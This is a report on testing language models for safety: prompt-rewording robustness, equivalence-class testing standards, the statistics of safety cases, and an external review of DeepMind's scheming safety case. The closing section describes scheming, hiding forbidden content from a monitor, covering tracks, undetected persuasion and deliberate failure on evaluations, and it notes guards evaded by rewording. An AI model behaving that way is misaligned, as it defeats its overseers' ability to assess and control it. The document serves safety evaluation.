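Whether the gains extend to new kinds of rewording depends on the method. Prompt-TIES was tested on new tasks and new templates, so its gains in the small models carried over to wordings absent from training. Another method directly penalised differences between a model's output probabilities for different wordings. In the Llama models, it made these probabilities more alike on new examples with familiar templates, but the advantage disappeared on new tasks and templates.

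Making a model's internal representations of equivalent prompts more alike did not reliably help either. Sadrieh raised a measure of this similarity from 0.21 to 0.61 in one of the two small models and from 0.08 to 0.61 in the other. The answers became no more consistent, and average scores fell by 0.4 and 4.4 points.

Sadrieh's templates were all paraphrases or changes of structure, so the results don't show whether the training helps with typos. Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models on paraphrases, and the benefits carried over only partly to unfamiliar styles.

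## Case reports: testing evidence in standards and safety cases

Official guidance for testing software, including the software that flies airliners, relies on equivalence classes. Aviation developers supplement tests based on these classes with other evidence about the code. People who argue that a language model is safe lack much of that evidence.

### What aviation and testing standards require

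DO-178C is the main guidance for aircraft software. *Equivalence Class Testing* (Cantone, 2020), a US Navy report, examines how DO-178C uses the term "equivalence class". DO-178C defines the classes so that testing a representative value is "equivalent to a test of other values of the class". Developers are to test numerical inputs with values from each valid class and at the boundaries, and to use values from invalid classes to test how the program handles abnormal inputs.

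This turns the uniformity hypothesis into a definition. A group of inputs that lacks the property isn't an equivalence class, but the definition gives no way to check whether a group has it. Cantone proposes grouping inputs that send the program down the same code path, and concludes that one input from each group is enough. Myers's comparison a−b < c, which treats 1 and 10 as close, shows that one input per path can be too few even for ordinary code. A plain neural network sends every input down the same path, so the rule would require only one test.

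An aviation software forum, in an opinion published by EUROCAE, instead says tests should come from the software's requirements. Developers then check how much of the code those tests ran, to a degree that depends on how critical the software is. They do this partly to find functions that the requirements don't include. This would reveal Myers's special check for the triangle 3842, because none of the six triangle tests runs that line. Neural networks have no good substitute for this coverage check. Neuron coverage, the best-known attempt, had no consistent relationship with finding errors.

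For software in general, the international standard for test techniques is ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-4, *Software and systems engineering* (2021). IEEE (2021) lists this second edition as active, replacing the 2015 edition. The standard describes twelve specification-based techniques, including equivalence partitioning, boundary value analysis, random testing and metamorphic testing. *The software testing technical terms*, a glossary by the testing company imbus, draws on the 29119 series to define a class as containing values that "can reasonably be expected to be treated similarly". This definition makes a weaker claim than the one in DO-178C, because a reasonable expectation can still be wrong.

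*4.2.1 Equivalence Partitioning*, a copy of ISTQB's teaching text, defines coverage as the number of classes with at least one tested value divided by the number the tester identified. Myers's booby-trapped triangle program passes all six tests, which together reach 100% coverage.

With prompts, the coverage figure depends heavily on how the tester defines the classes. If a tester tries 370 harmful requests in one wording each and counts each request as a class, coverage is 100%, and testing more wordings cannot raise it. If each request has five forms and the tester counts each form as a class, the same 370 tests give 20% coverage.

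The ISTQB text also recommends testing invalid classes one at a time, because one failure can hide another. But a tester who tests a language model this way will miss the effects of combined changes. In Brittlebench, some pairs of changes to a question hurt performance far more than single changes did.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a technical specification numbered TS 42119-2, sets out how to apply the 29119 series to AI systems. Testers choose techniques according to the risks of the system and of its development and maintenance. The specification adds detail about how to test AI with techniques already in the series, which include equivalence partitioning, random testing and metamorphic testing.

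### What testing tools count

The tools testers use also affect what testers report. Dobslaw and colleagues examined six popular open-source tools for testing software built on language models: Opik, DeepEval, RAGAs, Promptfoo, Phoenix and Giskard. Several can create extra inputs. Opik can vary a prompt by removing punctuation, changing capitalization or switching language, and Promptfoo can generate attacks.

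None of the six tools has an explicit way to combine repeated runs of one prompt, or results from several variants of a prompt, into a single verdict. Phoenix averages repeated runs, and the other five treat each run as a separate result. None measures how well a set of inputs covers the possible variations.

A tester who runs 100 items in five wordings each may see only 500 separate results and a pass rate, which does not show whether the failures fall on a few items or on many. Any developer's report that gives only a pass rate has the same problem. To interpret the rate, a reader needs to know how many items the developer tested, how many wordings each item had, how many times the developer ran each wording, and how many items failed at least once.

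Testers can fill the gap with a few lines of their own code, and Dobslaw and colleagues give examples. In one experiment, they had an AI agent create a set of flashcards in a phone app, ten times with each of two older models. The agent succeeded once with GPT-3.5 and nine times with GPT-4o. A single run with GPT-4o would probably have passed, and the tester would not have learned that the agent sometimes fails.

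They also sketch a rule for deciding when a set of inputs is large enough. Their example is a program that sorts software problem reports into four categories:

- Each category has at least 50 reports.
- Each report has three variants with small changes to spacing, punctuation or formatting.
- A fifth of the reports have two further versions that bring them close to a neighbouring category.

That makes at least 880 prompts. The last group resembles boundary value analysis and tests whether the answer changes when it should. But the first three variants cover only superficial changes, so a program could pass them all and still fail on a paraphrase. Dobslaw and colleagues offer the numbers as an illustration and do not derive them from measured failure rates.

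### A short safety argument, written out

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Here is a very short one for a language model:

1. Testers sent the model 1,000 requests for help with fraud, each in one wording and with one run.
2. The model refused all 1,000.
3. *(Unstated)* What is true of the tested requests is true of the untested ones.
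4. Therefore, the model will refuse requests for help with fraud.

Without step 3, the conclusion does not follow. But step 3 could mean any of the three claims about a class, and each needs different evidence:

| Meaning of step 3 | What the 1,000 refusals show | What else would support it |
|---|---|---|
| All requests for help with fraud behave alike | They are consistent with it, but so are many models that sometimes fail | A proof, or an understanding of the model's workings that covers the whole class |
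| At most a small share of such requests in real use get help | The share is below about 0.3% at 95% confidence, if the requests are random draws from real use | More draws from real use, and checks on the judge |
| Nobody can find a request that gets help, with stated effort and access | Very little | Failed attempts by skilled people or programs that adapt their prompts to the model's answers |

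Testing more wordings can disprove a claim in the first meaning but can never prove it. For a claim in the third meaning, the testers must report how hard they searched, because an attacker with more time or with access to the weights may succeed where they failed.

The second meaning is the easiest to support, and it leads to the more careful conclusion that at most 0.3% of the fraud requests users send over the next six months will get help. If users send a million such requests, up to 3,000 could get harmful answers. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the answers contain.

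Even this version holds only if the requests are a random sample of real use, users' habits do not change much, the model and its instructions stay the same, and the model does not behave better because it recognises a test. The judge must also notice harmful answers. If it misses one in five, finding none among 1,000 supports a limit of about 0.37%, not 0.3%. That correction is small, but if the requests came from a public benchmark instead of real use, the 0.3% has no clear meaning for users.

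### Why testing alone cannot give high assurance

A failure rate of 0.3% would be intolerable for some systems. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that tests alone cannot support the much stronger claims these systems need. Their June 2025 revision uses airliners as an example. A failure that prevents safe flight and landing should never happen in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type, which can total a billion flights. At about 90 minutes per flight, this requires a failure rate of no more than about one per billion hours.

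Suppose a system runs for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it. Bloomfield and Rushby put the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing at about 50%. One way to arrive at this figure is to assume at the start that every failure rate is equally likely. After n passed tests, the chance that the next m tests also pass is then

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

This is about one half when m = n, and about 9% when m = 10n. To have even a 50% chance of a billion hours without a failure, engineers would therefore have to test for a billion hours. That is about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

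Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish four levels of assurance. The last column applies the zero-failure bound, counting one test for each hour or use:

| Level of assurance | Failure rate | Passes needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| Modest | 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| Strong (fatal accidents in aircraft and cars) | 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |
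| Exceptional (threats to humanity's existence) | 1 in a trillion | about 3 trillion |

They call these levels speculative, since the right target depends on how many systems are in use and what harm they can do. They also warn that even the first row is demanding, because it depends on much the same assumptions as the 0.3% in the fraud example.

Aircraft software can reach the third row because engineers also examine how it works and how its developers built it. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that if this examination makes engineers 95% confident that the software has no faults, n hours without a failure make another 10n likely. Most of that confidence comes from the examination, because a 95% chance of having no faults already gives the software at least a 95% chance of passing any number of tests before any testing. In the worst case, n passes raise the chance of passing the next 10n only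 to about 96%.

The same reasoning lets an airline begin carefully. Engineers might use 10,000 hours of tests to justify the first 100,000 hours of service, then use that service to justify a longer period. A company that releases a language model to a few users first is doing something similar, but it lacks the prior 95%, so its experience with those users justifies much less.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible at present to understand neural networks well enough, so they recommend treating the network as an unreliable part and building protection around it. A guard checks the network's outputs while the system runs, and further guards may check the first. Where possible, the last guard should be conventional software simple enough for engineers to examine fully.

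Testing a model and its guard separately can take far fewer tests than testing the whole system. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to 1 request in 1,000, and the guard misses 1 harmful answer in 100. Then a harmful answer gets past the guard in 1 request in 100,000. Supporting that rate by testing the whole system would take about 300,000 passes. Testing the parts separately takes about 3,000 passes for the model and 300 blocked harmful answers for the guard, although the confidence that both limits hold may then be only 90%.

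However, the 300 answers must resemble the ones that the model lets through. If the model passed all its tests, the testers have no such answers and must get them elsewhere. Unusual wording that defeats the model might also defeat the guard. Pinneri and Louizos found that rewording an unsafe answer often got it past a guard model, so the miss rate could be far above 1% for the unsafe answers that the model lets through.

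Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recognise part of this difficulty in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They argue that training cannot remove all of a language model's defects, because there are huge numbers of them and each is rare. Such systems need external checks, but checking free text will probably require more AI. For some tasks, they suggest running several copies of a model with slightly different inputs, for example to look for bias.

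An operator could use the same idea for safety by rewording each request and refusing it if the model refuses any version. This would block harmful requests that the model refuses only in some wordings. It would also block more harmless requests, since rewording triggered refusals of those too in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

### The case for bounded claims and varied evidence

Other researchers hope to make safety cases work for advanced models by making weaker claims. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares two claims a developer could make about cyber risk. One is that the model poses no such risk, but the developer will struggle to justify much confidence in that. The other is that the probability of damage above a stated amount is no more than a stated percentage. This claim is weaker, but the evidence may support it better.

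The two probabilities are easy to confuse. Barrett and colleagues compare the claim to a weather forecast, such as "It will be sunny tomorrow." How far to trust that forecast is a separate matter, which depends on how often the forecaster is right, say 19 times out of 20. In the fraud example, the 0.3% is part of the claim, and doubts about the judge or the sample reduce confidence in the claim.

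Each of these doubts lowers confidence in the whole argument. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-part fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse. All seven parts had to hold, so 95% confidence in the fragment required 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They expect developers to find this very hard, especially for judgements about the future, and a complete safety case has many more parts. The revised fraud argument has five main assumptions. If they are independent and we are 95% confident in each, we can be only 77% confident in all five.

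They suggest that several different arguments for the same claim could help. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 96%. But two sets of tests with canonical prompts would both depend on the same unstated step about untested wordings. If that step is wrong, both arguments fail. A second argument adds much more if it relies on something else, such as a guard or a record of the model's behaviour in use.

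*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, by Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), describes what a safety case can use besides test results: evidence about a model's internal mechanisms, formal proofs, expert judgement, comparisons and data from operation. Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases are designed for systems specified in advance, whereas developers discover many of a language model's abilities after training it. They therefore want developers to use statistical and other inconclusive reasoning in safety cases, as well as deduction, and to update the cases as they learn more.

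Lee and colleagues propose comparing a new system with what it replaces when nobody can say what the right output is. A developer might claim that a new model helps with no more fraud requests than the current one. This avoids having to agree on an acceptable rate, but the result may still depend on how the prompts are worded. In Brittlebench, a single kind of rewording often changed which of two models scored higher, so a comparison on canonical prompts may not hold for other prompts. Lee and colleagues also point out that a supplier can update a model without telling the organisation that uses it. The tests in the safety case would then have been run on a model that is no longer in use.

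The two camps disagree less than it may seem. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend structured safety arguments, and Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield and Rushby developed. Both groups accept that tests can support modest claims. They disagree mostly about severe harms. Bounded claims do not remove that problem, because supporting a low enough bound again takes an impossible number of tests. Forecasts of rare failures could let the same number of tests support stronger claims, but some of these forecasts were far off.

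### An external review of a published safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of its most advanced models. It concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer does not want. DeepMind argued that a model would need two abilities to cause severe harm in this way: the stealth of a highly skilled person, and situational awareness, which means knowing and using facts about itself and its surroundings. The evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities came from tasks that require them, so failing a task counted in favor of safety.

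Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found this evidence too weak to justify deploying a model that could cause severe harm. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests. The review does not independently confirm Bloomfield and Rushby's view, since Bloomfield took part in it and it uses the same statistical argument. According to the review, engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and no known method does this by black-box testing alone.

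That target comes from established safety-critical industries, and nobody has shown that it is right for scheming. The reviewers also judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make one.

The reviewers' objection to the choice of tests applies whatever the target is. DeepMind used eleven tasks to test situational awareness. In nine of them, the model had to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. Of the other two, one involved a broken tool and the other involved information in log files. The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests.

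Suppose a model without situational awareness fails such a task 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 70% of the time because the task also requires persistence and skill with tools. One failure multiplies the odds that the model lacks awareness by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. Eleven independent failures multiply the odds by about 29, but three multiply them by only about 2.5. The reviewers gave no such figures because they considered any estimate of these probabilities too subjective.

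The stealth tests had a similar weakness. The reviewers found that only two of the five meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. One required the model to cover its tracks, and the other required it to phrase forbidden content so that a monitor would not notice it. A third, about breaking rules over a long task, is of little use for measuring stealth because a model could also fail it through poor planning. The reviewers counted the other two as weak evidence against the claim. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected, though this may reflect persuasiveness more than stealth.

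For both abilities, the reviewers concluded that the results moderately support the claim that the model does not reliably succeed at these particular tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the ability that would matter in real use. For instance, the tasks mostly took place within a single session, while a deployed model might gather information over many sessions or receive it from other software.

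A claim of inability is also harder to support than a claim about how a model usually behaves. A model that fails a task in one wording may succeed in another, or with better tools. The tester therefore has to look for the conditions in which the model does best, just as someone testing for harmful answers has to look for the prompts that produce them. The model might also fail on purpose, a problem that the fraud tests share only in part. A model with enough stealth would defeat the tests meant to detect stealth. The reviewers point out that these tests record what a model does, so they cannot distinguish a model that is unaware of its situation from one that is aware and chooses not to act.

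DeepMind had already listed several of these weaknesses in its safety case, including deliberate failure and tasks that might be too specific, but maintained that the argument would hold in the near future. In response, the reviewers asked for an estimate of how large the remaining risks are and a reason to accept them, both missing from the safety case. DeepMind had an opportunity to comment on a draft of the review.
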